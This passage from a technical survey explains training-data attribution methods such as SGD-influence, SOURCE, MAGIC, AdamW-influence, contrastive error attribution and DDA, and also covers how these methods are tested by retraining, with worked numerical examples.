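As *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains, TracIn keeps the training set fixed and looks at how the model changes over time. It does not estimate what would happen without an example. Pruthi and colleagues consider this an advantage when the data contain near-copies. Each copy has a leave-one-out effect near zero, but TracIn still gives it a score based on its own updates. This score does not predict the effect of removing an example, because later updates can undo earlier ones.

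### SGD-influence

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) defines SGD-influence, which measures the effect of removing one training example. Two runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches in the same order, except that the second run skips the example. SGD-influence is the difference between the parameters of the two runs.

When the second run skips the example, the parameters separate by η/*b* times the example's gradient. From then on, the two runs compute gradients at slightly different points. If the parameters differ by δ, the gradients differ by about *H*δ, where *H* is the Hessian of the loss on the current batch. After the next update, the difference is

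$$\delta_{t+1}\approx(I-\eta_t H_t)\,\delta_t$$

Repeating this until the final parameters θ_T gives the score of an example used at step *s*:

$$\text{score}(z,q)=\frac{\eta_s}{b}\,\nabla L(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\Big[(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_s)$$

If the run used the example several times, the score is the sum of these terms. Dropping the product in square brackets leaves a sum of gradient dot products, as in TracIn, except that SGD-influence takes the query's gradient at the end of training, while TracIn takes it at each step.

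For example, if a model has one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, each factor in the product is 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8. If an early example moves the weight by 1, training on the other examples shrinks that displacement to 0.8 after one more step, 0.64 after two, and about 0.11 after ten.

TracIn counts the early move in full and attributes the pull back to the later examples. But the later examples pull the weight back only because the early one moved it, so removing the early example would change the final weight by just 11% of the original move. With a curvature of 0.01, 99% of the move would remain, and TracIn would be nearly right. TracIn therefore overestimates influence most for early examples that act along sharply curved directions.

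Hara and colleagues compute the scores by saving the parameters at every step and then working backwards through the run. They start with the query's gradient *u* and, at each step, compute the scores of the examples in that batch and replace *u* with *u* − η*Hu*. One such pass scores the whole training set for one query without writing out a Hessian. Storage is the main obstacle. A billion parameters take up 4 gigabytes at four bytes each, so saving 10,000 steps would take 40 terabytes. In 2024, *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reported that the largest model anyone had applied this exact calculation to had 300,000 parameters.

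To test the estimates, Hara and colleagues trained small networks on 200 examples and repeated the run without each example in turn. They compared the rankings of estimated and true effects using Kendall's tau, another rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. On handwritten digits, SGD-influence scored 0.45 and the influence function 0.27. On a tabular dataset, the figures were 0.75 and 0.54. The test favoured SGD-influence because the repeated runs used identical batches, and SGD-influence estimates the effect of removing an example under that condition. For losses that aren't convex, the theoretical bound on the error grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps, so it guarantees little for long runs.

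Going back through only the last epoch (one pass over the data) takes less storage. Hara and colleagues used this shortcut to choose harmful examples, and removing them improved image classifiers about as much as removing those chosen by the full method. In the main experiment, however, they retrained the models without these examples only in the last of 20 epochs, so the test could not show what the shortcut misses in the first 19.

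### SOURCE

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* introduced SOURCE, which avoids saving every step. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient *ḡ*, the average curvature *H̄* and the learning rate as constant within each one. For a segment of *K* steps, the long product then becomes a matrix exponential, and the effects of removing the example's updates add up to a simple formula:

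$$S=\exp(-\eta K\bar H),\qquad r=\frac{1}{n}\,(I-S)\,\bar H^{-1}\,\bar g$$

Here *r* is the displacement from removing the example within the segment, and *S* gives the share of any earlier displacement that remains after the segment. With three segments, the total displacement is *r*₃ + *S*₃*r*₂ + *S*₃*S*₂*r*₁. The score is the dot product of this total with the query's gradient. SOURCE uses EK-FAC for the curvature, so it only has to apply the exponential to each eigenvalue.

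The table below extends the one-weight example. Suppose a training example takes part in all ten updates and always contributes 1 to the gradient, and the query's gradient is also fixed at 1. The entries show how far each method predicts the final weight would move if the training example were removed.

| Method | Curvature 2 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 1 | 1 |
| SGD-influence | 0.446 | 0.996 |
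| SOURCE, one segment | 0.432 | 0.995 |
| Influence function, no damping | 0.5 | 100 |
| Influence function, damping of 1 | 0.333 | 0.990 |

Without damping, the influence function gives the change that would result if training continued to the minimum. In the flat direction this is 100, but ten steps can produce a change of at most 1. SOURCE avoids this overestimate because its formula includes the number of steps. The formula behaves much like an influence function with damping of 1/(η*K*), which is 1 in this example. This similarity gives a reason to use damping and a way to choose its size.

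SOURCE can also handle training in several phases. If an example appears only in pretraining, the displacement it causes shrinks along sharply curved directions during the fine-tuning segment. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes six times as much compute as an EK-FAC influence function. A version that averages the parameters within each of three segments takes three times as much.

For networks trained for only three epochs, TracIn predicted retraining results better than influence functions did, and SOURCE did better than both. Influence functions had done better than TracIn on networks trained nearly to convergence. One would expect this pattern if incomplete convergence makes influence functions less accurate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes that SOURCE assumes gradients and curvature are stationary and independent within each segment.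 If they change quickly, SOURCE needs more segments and therefore more compute.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, include every training step and calculate the derivative exactly. They treat the whole training run as a function that takes a weight for each training example and returns the model's output on the query. The derivative of that output with respect to the weights is called a metagradient. To find it, they start with the query's gradient at the final parameters and work back one update at a time. At each update, they calculate how the output depends on the weights of the examples in the batch and on the parameters before the update.

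For plain SGD, this is the same calculation as SGD-influence. MAGIC also works with optimizers such as Adam. According to *GUILD* (2026), which applies MAGIC to imitation learning, the program saves only a few checkpoints and reruns the updates from the nearest earlier one whenever it needs the parameters in between.

Each MAGIC query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a query took 15 minutes on one A100 graphics processor. TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long for a single query, but their running time barely rises with more queries. MAGIC would therefore lose its speed advantage somewhere between 20 and 100 queries.

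Ilyas and Engstrom report that MAGIC achieves an LDS of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 when random 1% subsets of the training data are removed, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance.

These figures come from an unusual form of the test in which the retrained models had the same starting parameters and batch order as the original, so training noise did not lower the scores. The task was to predict how one specific model would have changed, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC usually predict the average over many possible runs. The two kinds of LDS are therefore not directly comparable, but the result shows that a derivative can predict the effect of small deletions almost perfectly when the randomness is fixed.

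MAGIC is still a linear estimate, so its accuracy falls as more data are removed. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.91 on CIFAR-10 after removing 1% of the data and 0.78 after removing 5%. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS was above 0.99 at both removal levels.

Training must also be smooth, meaning that a small change in the example weights cannot greatly change the derivative. Many standard training setups don't meet this condition. One solution Ilyas and Engstrom suggest is to train normally for a few hundred steps and attribute only what follows, but this leaves the earliest data without scores.

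Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the computation needed for many queries. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can process any weighted sum of queries. They used 50 such sums to estimate the scores for 500 queries, with an additional forward calculation for each sum. This took a tenth as many backward passes, but the LDS fell from 0.91 to 0.34 for the image classifier and from 0.995 to 0.39 for the language model. With 100 sums, the LDS was 0.45 and 0.55, respectively. So far, sharing passes loses much of the accuracy that makes MAGIC attractive. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) instead differentiates through segments of the run so that the method can handle larger models.

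### Errors from assuming the wrong optimizer

Most language models train with AdamW, but TracIn and SGD-influence use formulas derived for SGD. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They divide attribution errors into three types:

- Config-level errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model. The wrong optimizer is the main example.
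- Algorithm-level errors come from approximations in the method, such as treating the effect of a removal as linear.
- System-level errors come from rounding and from small random differences in how graphics processors carry out calculations. Retraining has these errors too, and they were small in the experiments.

An SGD update is proportional to the gradient, so removing an example changes the update by a fixed multiple of that example's gradient. AdamW instead keeps a running average *m* of the gradients and another, *v*, of their squares. It divides the first by the square root of the second, separately for each parameter:

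$$\text{change in }\theta=-\eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\varepsilon}+\lambda\,\theta\right)$$

Here λ is the weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Before using *m* and *v* in this formula, AdamW corrects them for having started at zero.

At the first step, the corrected averages are the gradient and its square. If a parameter's gradient is 3, the update is almost exactly η × 3/3 = η. If removing an example lowers the gradient to 2, the update is still about η × 2/2 = η. The SGD formula gives a change of η in this update, but the actual change is almost zero. The removal also changes *m* and *v*, which affect later updates.

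AdamW-influence follows all three quantities. It reduces the example's share of the gradient by an infinitesimal amount and tracks the resulting changes in the parameters, *m* and *v*. Write Δ for these changes. At every later step, the batch gradient *g* changes by Δ*g* = *H*Δθ, and the changes in the two averages (before their correction) become

$$\Delta m\leftarrow\beta_1\,\Delta m+(1-\beta_1)\,\Delta g,\qquad \Delta v\leftarrow\beta_2\,\Delta v+2(1-\beta_2)\,g\odot\Delta g$$

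where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages change, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Differentiating the AdamW update then gives the next change in the parameters. Tracking three quantities takes about three times as much memory and compute as the SGD version. Random projections would mix up the parameters that AdamW scales separately, so for larger models Deng and colleagues keep random subsets of the parameters and average the scores over several subsets.

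They compared the scores with the effect of leaving an example out of a single update and rerunning the rest of training. This differs from leave-one-out retraining because the example can still be used in later epochs. The SGD-influence baseline was a faster version of Hara and colleagues' method. The table gives rank correlations with the measured effects for models trained with AdamW.

| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
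|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| MLP, digits | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 |

AdamW-influence did better in every setting. When Deng and colleagues trained the digit classifiers with SGD instead, the order reversed. For the MLP at a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence scored 0.707 and AdamW-influence 0.047. This is strong evidence that the improvement comes from matching the formula to the optimizer, not from a generally better formula.

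The absolute results are less encouraging. The Llama model, which has about a billion parameters, trained for only 64 updates, on 512 examples in batches of eight. Even over this short run, the corrected method reached only 0.276 at the highest learning rate.

### Learning rate, remaining steps and data selection

The corrected method still assumes that the effect of removing an example is linear. A higher learning rate makes each update larger and the linear estimate less accurate, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. For the MLP, the correlation rose from 0.043 at a learning rate of 10⁻² to 0.948 at 10⁻⁶. Near the end of training, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly at all three learning rates that Deng and colleagues examined in detail. Training GPT-2 on four times as much text at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ lowered its correlation from 0.734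 to 0.327.

Deng and colleagues attribute most of the remaining error to the linear approximation. However, their method also replaces each Hessian with products of training gradients, and in the larger models it uses only some of the parameters. Their measure of the remaining error doesn't separate these effects.

They also derived an estimate of the error that requires no retraining. For parameter *i*, the error added at each step is roughly

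$$\eta\left(\frac{\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2}{\sqrt{v_i}}+\frac{(\Delta g_i)^2}{v_i}\right)$$

where *v* is the corrected average. The first term comes from the curved shape of the loss, and the second from AdamW's division by √*v*. Both grow with the square of the displacement, so examples that move the parameters a lot tend to have less reliable scores. On the digit classifiers, the estimated errors had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual ones.

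These results matter for data selection, where engineers use scores to decide which examples to train on. In offline selection, they score the data over a completed run and then retrain on the best examples. In online selection, they choose from a batch of candidates at each step, using each candidate's predicted effect on validation loss *K* steps later. A larger *K* captures more of an example's later effect but accumulates more error. For the MLP, the best *K* was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. The best *K* at 10⁻⁴ may be higher, since 25 was the largest value tested.

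Online AdamW-influence with a small or moderate *K* matched or beat the offline version in all four settings. In one of them, Llama 3.2-1B trained on half of the candidate examples from an instruction dataset. Its test perplexity (lower is better) was 1.886 with examples selected by online AdamW-influence, 1.957 with the offline version, 2.029 with online SGD-influence and 2.152 with offline TracIn.

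Deng and colleagues recommend choosing *K* together with the learning rate, and they expect offline selection to remain competitive when the learning rate is low or the run is short. Someone tracing a finished model's error to its source cannot shorten the horizon this way. If the faulty examples appeared early in training, their scores must cover nearly the whole run, and these estimates are least accurate over such long spans.

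## Scores that compare an error with its correction

Influence functions and trajectory scores measure how strongly a training example supports one output. If that output is an error, the top-ranked examples make it more likely, but they may also make the correct output more likely. For example, clean football reports are proponents of the faulty summary about China, but removing them would make the model worse at summarizing football reports without making it name the right country.

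Ladhak and colleagues therefore set the stricter goal of finding a set of training examples such that the model gives the right output after retraining without them. Lowering the probability of the error isn't enough for this, because the lost probability can go to another wrong summary.

Sindlinger and colleagues raise the same concern about correct outputs. A training example may score highly because it shares a feature with the query that merely occurs alongside the property under study. They cite an experiment in which researchers looking for a trait used scores based on the query's loss and instead found examples of the query's generic concepts.

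Large gradients make this worse. In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) used training images as queries, so the most influential example for each query should have been the image itself. On CIFAR-10, TracIn with five checkpoints ranked that image first for only 6% of queries. They explain that many other images had longer gradients in a similar direction.

### The contrastive score

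Let *ŷ* be the model's error and *y* the corrected output. The contrastive score of a training example *z* is

$$S^{c}(z)=S(z,\hat y)-S(z,y)$$

where *S* is any attribution score that is positive for proponents. A high value marks an example that supports the error more than the correction. Sindlinger and colleagues want to explain correct outputs, so they subtract in the opposite order.

Suppose a model has three weights, one for content that the two outputs share, one for the wrong entity and one for the right entity. The error's gradient is (1, 1, 0) and the correction's is (1, 0, 1). A clean article about the same topic has gradient (5, 0, 1), and a faulty training example has gradient (1, 2, 0). With plain dot products, the scores are:

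| Training example | Score for the error | Score for the correction | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, on topic | 5 | 6 | −1 |
| Faulty | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The plain score ranks the clean example first, by 5 to 3. But that example supports the correction even more strongly than the error, so removing it would make the wrong entity relatively more likely. The contrastive score ranks the faulty example first.

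Subtracting the two query gradients before taking the dot product gives the same result. Their difference is (0, 1, −1), in which the shared content has disappeared. For an influence function, this means

$$S^{c}(z)=\big(\nabla L(\hat y)-\nabla L(y)\big)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

so the contrast takes one extra query gradient and no extra work on the training data. The shared content may not disappear completely, however. If *H*⁻¹ has entries off its diagonal, an example's gradient on the shared weight can still affect the weights for the entities.

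Normalization can also interfere with the subtraction. A cosine score such as TrackStar's divides by the length of the query's vector. In the example, both query gradients have length √2, so the shared parts still cancel. If the correction's gradient were (1, 0, 3), the shared parts would become 0.71 and 0.32 after normalization and would no longer cancel.

The correction must also stay close to the error. Suppose a correct summary uses completely different words, and its gradient is (0.2, 0, 1). The difference is then (0.8, 1, −1), and the clean example again scores higher, 3 to 2.8. Ladhak and colleagues therefore edit the model's own output as little as possible. When a newspaper summary credited a travel article to a writer the article never mentioned, they deleted only the name.

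Changing even one word slightly changes the gradients of the tokens after it, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Tokens before the edit have gradients that are identical in both versions and cancel exactly. "China" is the first word of the faulty football summary, so no part of that summary cancels exactly.

### Two answers and many answers

If a model can give only two answers, the contrast does not change the ranking. Let *p* be the probability of the wrong answer, so the right one has probability 1 − *p*. The gradients of their logarithms are

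$$\nabla\log p=\frac{\nabla p}{p},\qquad \nabla\log(1-p)=-\frac{\nabla p}{1-p}$$

Both are multiples of the same vector, ∇*p*, and they point in opposite directions. Subtracting gives

$$\nabla\log p-\nabla\log(1-p)=\frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}=\frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla\log p$$

The contrastive score is therefore the plain score divided by 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.8, every training example's score becomes five times larger and their ranking stays the same.

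This proof covers one query and one set of parameters. The value of *p* differs between queries and checkpoints, so the contrast can change a ranking that sums scores over several of them. The proof also doesn't cover more than two classes, although Ladhak and colleagues consider the contrast unnecessary with a few classes too. With three answers, a training example can raise the probability of both the wrong answer and the correct one by lowering that of the third. It is then a proponent of the wrong answer, but its contrastive score may be zero.

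In open-ended text, nearly all the probability belongs to outputs other than the error and its correction. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different texts of 20 tokens. The faulty summary and its correction can therefore both become more likely at the expense of the rest, as happens whenever the model gets better at writing about football.

### Contrastive Error Attribution

Ladhak and colleagues built the contrast into an algorithm called Contrastive Error Attribution (CEA), which estimates the score from changes in loss:

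1. Collect a few errors of the same kind and write a correction for each. For the swapped country names, they used five summaries per swap and put the original name back.
2. Load a saved checkpoint and train it for a few steps on the errors, which gives parameters θ_err.
3. Load the same checkpoint again and train it for the same number of steps on the corrections, which gives θ_cor.
4. Compute each training example's loss with both sets of parameters and subtract: *L*(*z*, θ_cor) − *L*(*z*, θ_err).
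5. Train a classifier to distinguish the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest-scoring ones, and use it to rank the whole training set.

A faulty example tends to get a high score in step 4 because training on the corrections makes the example harder for the model to predict, while training on the errors makes it easier. Engineers can then remove the top-ranked examples and retrain the model.

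For the swapped names, Ladhak and colleagues took three steps from an early checkpoint, at one twentieth of the learning rate they had used for fine-tuning. Longer runs, larger steps and later checkpoints worked somewhat less well.

When the steps are small, the loss difference reduces to a gradient dot product. After *T* steps with learning rate η, θ_cor is approximately θ₀ − η*T*∇*L*(*y*), and θ_err is approximately θ₀ − η*T*∇*L*(*ŷ*). A first-order expansion of the loss on *z* then gives

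$$L(z,\theta_{cor})-L(z,\theta_{err})\approx\eta T\,\nabla L(z)^{\top}\big(\nabla L(\hat y)-\nabla L(y)\big)$$

This is the contrastive dot product multiplied by η*T*. If η*T* is 0.01 in the three-weight example, training on the error lowers the faulty example's loss by 0.03, and training on the correction lowers it by 0.01. The score is 0.02, which is 0.01 times the contrastive score of 2.

CEA with small steps therefore ignores the curvature of the training loss, as GradSim does. Ladhak and colleagues describe loss differences as more exact than gradient products, which is true for measuring how training on the query changes the loss on each training example. But the usual goal of attribution is to measure how training on each example affects the query.

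Ko and colleagues studied when the two directions agree. Swapping the query and the training example leaves the influence function's score unchanged because the Hessian is symmetric. The same is true of TracIn because the order of a dot product makes no difference. They also compared the directions by retraining models on handwritten digits. The effects in the two directions had a correlation of 0.998 for single examples in logistic regression and 0.964 for groups of examples in a convolutional network. But the groups contained anywhere from 0% to 100% wrong labels, which made their effects large and easy to rank, so the result is weaker evidence for groups that differ only slightly.

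The swap saves computation because training on a few queries often takes less work than computing gradients for the training data, as *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) also notes. CEA needs only two forward passes per training example, which compute the loss without its gradient. In a test with one vision model, Ko and colleagues found that computing a gradient took up to 10.9 times as much time and 5.4 times as much memory as a forward pass.

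CEA needs new steps and two more passes over all the training data for each additional kind of error, whereas stored training gradients can be reused. If computing a gradient takes 10.9 times as long as a forward pass, CEA is faster for up to five kinds of error. Beyond that, gradients would be faster if there were room to store them.

Loss differences can also work without a correction. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) trains two copies of the original model, one for ten steps that make the model's output more likely and the other for ten steps that make it less likely. A training example's score is the absolute difference between its losses under the two copies. Using both directions cancels the second-order error in the estimate, much as measuring a slope on both sides of a point does.

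It does not cancel the shared content, though. Apart from a simple curvature correction, the result is proportional to twice the plain score, so the clean example in the table would score 10 and the faulty one 6. Taking the absolute value also makes proponents and opponents indistinguishable.

### The classifier

Scores for individual examples are noisy, so CEA's last step is meant to replace them with a general pattern learned by a classifier. The classifier is a version of Electra, a pretrained text model, fine-tuned on 1,000 of the roughly 200,000 training pairs. Ladhak and colleagues added it because the scores alone reliably found the most obvious errors but became less precise when used to recover more than half of the faulty examples.

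The classifier takes only the text of a training example as input, so two examples with the same wording get the same rank even if only one of them affected the model. Its output is therefore not an attribution score. It suits data cleaning, where the aim is to find every example with the same fault, but is less suited to determining which examples affected the model.

Always taking the top 500 examples could also cause problems when faults are rare. The smallest group of swapped names contained 722 examples, so a perfect ranking could fill the top 500 with real errors. If only 100 examples were faulty, the classifier would train on at least 400 clean examples labeled as errors.

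CEA also assumes that the training data contains faulty examples. It ranks examples whether or not any are faulty, and Ladhak and colleagues acknowledge that some errors may come from misleading patterns in otherwise clean data. It is unclear whether removing the top-ranked examples would reduce those errors.

### The logistic margin loss

A contrast can also cover a whole class of outputs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies grammar using hundreds of minimal pairs for each grammatical phenomenon. In one pair, "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is acceptable, and the version ending in "herself" is not. Gradient-based attribution can't directly explain accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, though that would be the obvious quantity to choose. Accuracy changes in jumps, so its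 gradient is zero almost everywhere.

Dai and colleagues start instead from the margin, the difference between the two log-probabilities:

$$m=\log p(x^{+})-\log p(x^{-})$$

Here *x*⁺ is the acceptable sentence and *x*⁻ the unacceptable one. The gradient of the margin gives an ordinary contrastive score. The logistic margin loss is

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(m),\qquad \sigma(m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}=\frac{p(x^{+})}{p(x^{+})+p(x^{-})}$$

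The last expression is the probability of choosing the acceptable sentence if these were the only two sentences available. The loss in effect turns each pair into a two-class problem. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\ell=-\sigma(-m)\,\nabla m$$

so each pair's contrast has weight σ(−*m*):

| Margin | Probability of choosing the acceptable sentence | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
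| −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

For a single pair, the weight multiplies every training example's score by the same number, so the ranking does not change. The weight can change the ranking when the loss averages over many pairs. An uncertain pair, with a margin near zero, counts about 75 times as much as one that the model gets right with a margin of 5, and about half as much as one that it gets badly wrong.

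As a result, a few failures can dominate. Suppose a model has a margin of 5 on 90 pairs and −2 on another 10. The 10 failures have 94% of the total weight, so the top-ranked training examples would mainly be those that help with the failures. These may differ from the examples that taught the model the other 90 pairs. Averaging the plain margins would weight every pair equally. Averaging σ(*m*) would give weight mainly to the uncertain pairs, because its slope is close to zero at both extremes.

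Each phenomenon can include several types of minimal pair. Dai and colleagues average within each type and then across types, so that types with more pairs do not get more weight. This gives one gradient per phenomenon, so they score each training sentence once, however many pairs there are. They use EK-FAC for the curvature and divide by the training gradient's length, as RelatIF does. They then test the top-ranked sentences by retraining.

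### Debias and Denoise Attribution

A fine-tuned model can also be compared with its base model. Before fine-tuning on any faulty pair, the summarizer's base model has learned a good deal about football, so two football reports may already have similar gradients. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) treats this earlier similarity as a bias and subtracts it, in a method called Debias and Denoise Attribution (DDA).

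Let θ₀ be the base model's parameters and θ₁ to θ_N the checkpoints after each epoch of fine-tuning. At each of them, DDA computes the gradient dot product

$$D_t(z,q)=\nabla L(q,\theta_t)^{\top}\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

It then averages over the fine-tuned checkpoints, which is the "denoise" step, and subtracts the base model's score, which is the "debias" step:

$$A(z,q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}D_t(z,q)-D_0(z,q)$$

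For example, if a clean report scores 9 on the base model and 9.5 on average during fine-tuning, its corrected score is 0.5. A faulty example that goes from 4 to 6 has a corrected score of 2, so it now ranks above the clean report.

In its last step, DDA subtracts the score for a group of outputs without the error from the score for a group with it. Wu and colleagues collected 50 summaries for each group. This requires someone to sort the outputs but not to write corrections. The two groups summarize different articles, so their shared content cancels only on average.

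With a constant learning rate, DDA's denoise step gives the same ranking as TracIn over the fine-tuned checkpoints. DDA differs in its debias step, which subtracts the base model's term, whereas TracIn would add that term if it included the base model's checkpoint.

### Testing the derivation

Wu and colleagues present the subtraction as a consequence of incomplete training. They assume that giving *z* extra weight ε changes the final parameters by −εη times an "effective gradient",

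$$\nabla L(z,\theta')-W\,\nabla L(z,\theta_0)$$

where θ′ are the fine-tuned parameters and *W* sets how much the base model counts. They assume the minus sign and do not derive it. Two steps of gradient descent are enough to check it. If *z* has extra weight ε in both steps, differentiating the final parameters gives

$$\frac{d\theta_2}{d\epsilon}=-\eta\Big[\nabla L(z,\theta_1)+(I-\eta H)\,\nabla L(z,\theta_0)\Big]$$

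The base model's gradient has a plus sign and is multiplied by the factor *I* − η*H* from SGD-influence. With one weight, a learning rate of 0.1 and curvature 2, that factor is 0.8. If the gradient of *z* is 3 at the base model and 1 after the first step, the weight moves by −0.1 × (1 + 0.8 × 3) = −0.34 per unit of ε. Subtracting the base gradient with *W* = 1 predicts +0.2, in the wrong direction. A minus sign would be right here only if the learning rate times the curvature exceeded 1, so that each step overshot the minimum.

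The derivation then sets the learning rate equal to the inverse Hessian, by comparison with Newton's method, which multiplies each gradient by *H*⁻¹. But a learning rate is one number, so this requires the loss to have the same curvature in every direction. With the learning rate of 10⁻⁵ that Wu and colleagues used, that curvature would have to be 100,000.

Soon afterwards they drop the inverse Hessian. They argue that it is unstable for large language models and that three earlier papers show it has little effect on the scores. The papers give weak support for this:

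- TracIn has no Hessian because it adds up the effects of training steps. That does not show that removing the Hessian from an influence function is harmless.
- Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, describe replacing the Hessian with the identity as a simplification. They report that their own method, which keeps the Hessian's largest eigenvalues, is as accurate as TracIn or better.
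- Anand, Tan and Minakova (2023), in *Influence Scores at Scale for Efficient Language Data Sampling*, compared five scores for choosing which training data to discard. None of the five uses a Hessian, so the comparison could not show what leaving it out does.

However, *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) found that more accurate curvature generally gave a higher LDS, with smaller gains near convergence. This result, from small digit classifiers retrained about 5,000 times per setting, makes it unsafe to assume that curvature hardly matters. It does not settle what happens in a model with 7 billion parameters, because the networks were tiny and the paper did not test the identity matrix.

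Introducing the Hessian and then removing it does not change DDA's ranking, because keeping η as a number gives the same formula multiplied by a constant. The assumed minus sign does affect the ranking.

The final formula also differs from the derived one, in which both terms use the query's gradient at the fine-tuned parameters. The final formula subtracts the base model's complete score, which uses the query's gradient at the base parameters. Wu and colleagues also replace *W* with an adjustable number β, but leave β out of the final formula, as if it were 1. They tried values from 0 to 1.5 on one checkpoint and found that performance levelled off as β increased.

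DDA is therefore best understood as measuring how much fine-tuning increased the similarity of two gradients. A faulty example whose gradient already matched the query's in the base model could score low even if it helped cause the error. The method may still be good at finding planted errors, as Wu and colleagues report, but the case for it rests on their experiments.

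## Tests by retraining the model

A derivation shows what a score estimates when its assumptions hold, but neural networks break most of those assumptions. To test whether the scores are still accurate, researchers change the training data, retrain the model, and compare the actual change in its output on the query with the change the scores predicted. They can delete random subsets, as in the linear datamodeling score (LDS), or delete or reweight the examples with the highest scores. They can also ignore the scores and remove every example with a known property, such as a grammatical construction.

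If two training runs differ only in their data, any difference between the models beyond chance variation comes from the data. Retraining therefore gives the most direct evidence available of how data affects a model. But each result holds only for the kind of change tested. A method that predicts the effect of random deletions may still fail to predict the effect of removing every example of one kind.

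Retraining takes far more compute than scoring. Hong and colleagues could train roughly 5,000 networks per setting in their curvature experiments because the training set had only 1,617 images of 8 × 8 pixels. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that can compute scores with several gradient methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using four graphics processors. Nobody can pretrain such a model hundreds of times to check the scores, so retraining tests use small models or short fine-tuning runs. Researchers can reuse models retrained on random subsets for any number of queries, but testing the deletion of top-ranked examples requires a new run for each query.

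### The fragility result

Basu, Pope and Feizi reported an early negative result in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). According to Hong and colleagues, the paper showed that influence estimates could disagree with leave-one-out retraining, and that the estimates' accuracy depended on the network's depth, the regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small) and the choice of query.

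Epifano and colleagues later attributed part of this result to the design of the evaluation. Bae and colleagues argued that the damped formula approximates the proximal Bregman response function, so one should not expect it to match retraining. Both replies help explain the mismatch, but neither shows that the scores predict retraining. The retraining results may also have been too noisy to test the scores reliably.

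### Noise between training runs

Suppose the log-probability of "China" varies between training runs on the same data with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing one faulty pair lowers it by 0.001 on average. Measuring that effect with a standard error half its size would take 80,000 runs with the pair and 80,000 without it. If someone instead removes 100 pairs whose effects add up to 0.1, eight runs of each kind give the same relative precision.

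Noise this large also limits how well any method can score. By the noise formula of Vary and colleagues, even a method that predicts every average effect perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.02. This assumes that examples are removed one at a time, that effects are about 0.001, and that the model is retrained five times for each example.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, therefore describe leave-one-out retraining as noisy, not broken. They treat each training run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models, and ask how that distribution changes when someone removes an example. The distributional influence of an example *z* is

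$$\text{DistInf}(z)=\Delta\big(\text{outputs of models trained with }z,\ \text{outputs of models trained without }z\big)$$

where Δ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. It can be the difference in means, the increase in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The choice can change which examples count as influential. Suppose four runs with a certain training pair give "China" probabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and four runs without it give 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Both means are 0.5, so the pair has no influence on the mean. But without the pair, the variance rises from 0.005 to 0.16, and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of runs is 0.35. The LDS would not detect this effect because it uses average outputs.

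Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a similar case in a small regression problem. Removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another shifted it only modestly but made predictions vary much more between training runs. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose examples whose removal should make the results vary less between runs, and the results did vary less when they retrained without those examples.

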